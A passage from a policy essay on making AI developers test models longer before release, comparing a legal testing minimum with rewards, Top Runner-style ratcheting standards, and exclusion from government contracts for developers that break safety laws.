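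Like liability itself, this design is weakest for the largest disasters. A developer that could pay at most $2 billion expects to lose no more than $30 million after four weeks of testing, so even full protection would not cover the $36 million shortfall.

### A legal minimum with rewards above it

A law could require seven weeks of testing, and a tax credit or contract could reward developers that do ten weeks. In the example, seven weeks costs the developer $9 million and ten weeks $36 million, so the reward would have to cover only the $27 million difference. The legal minimum would also apply to developers that don't want the reward, so no company could gain customers by releasing after four weeks of testing.

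However, the reward gives companies a reason to oppose a higher minimum. If the law required eight weeks instead of seven, the cost of meeting the minimum would rise to $16 million and the government could cut the reward to $20 million. Each developer would then receive $7 million less per release for the same ten weeks of work.

Lawmakers could decide in advance that each rewarded standard becomes compulsory after a few years. Japan's Top Runner programme has done something similar for energy efficiency since the late 1990s, using the most efficient product on the market as the basis for a standard that all manufacturers must later meet. An AI developer might hide its best testing methods to avoid having to use them permanently, so the government should reward only developers that share their methods with the regulator.

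### Public money only for developers that obey the law

Governments could also refuse to buy from developers that break safety laws. This would make a law with small fines, such as California's, much more powerful. A developer that earned $500 million a year in profit from public contracts would lose $1.5 billion if the government excluded it for three years. A 2.4% chance of that loss would cover the $36 million shortfall.

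American agencies can already exclude suppliers for serious misconduct, but they don't always want to. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and the suspension lasted more than a year. But Siemens kept its right to bid after pleading guilty in a large bribery case in 2008. An agency that relies on one developer's models might also be reluctant to exclude that developer.

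A broader rule could also face political opposition. In 2014 President Obama ordered agencies to consider companies' violations of labour law before awarding large contracts. A court blocked most of the resulting rules in 2016, and Congress cancelled them the next year. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that officials might also use exclusion to punish a company they dislike. A rule that required a finding by a court or an independent regulator before exclusion would be safer.

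Exclusion from government contracts would have little effect on developers that sell nothing to the government. It could also make a weak law less effective. Developers already have a reason to promise little in the plans that SB 53 enforces, and the risk of losing $1.5 billion would give them a stronger one. The law would need to set a minimum standard of testing before the government could safely add such a large penalty.
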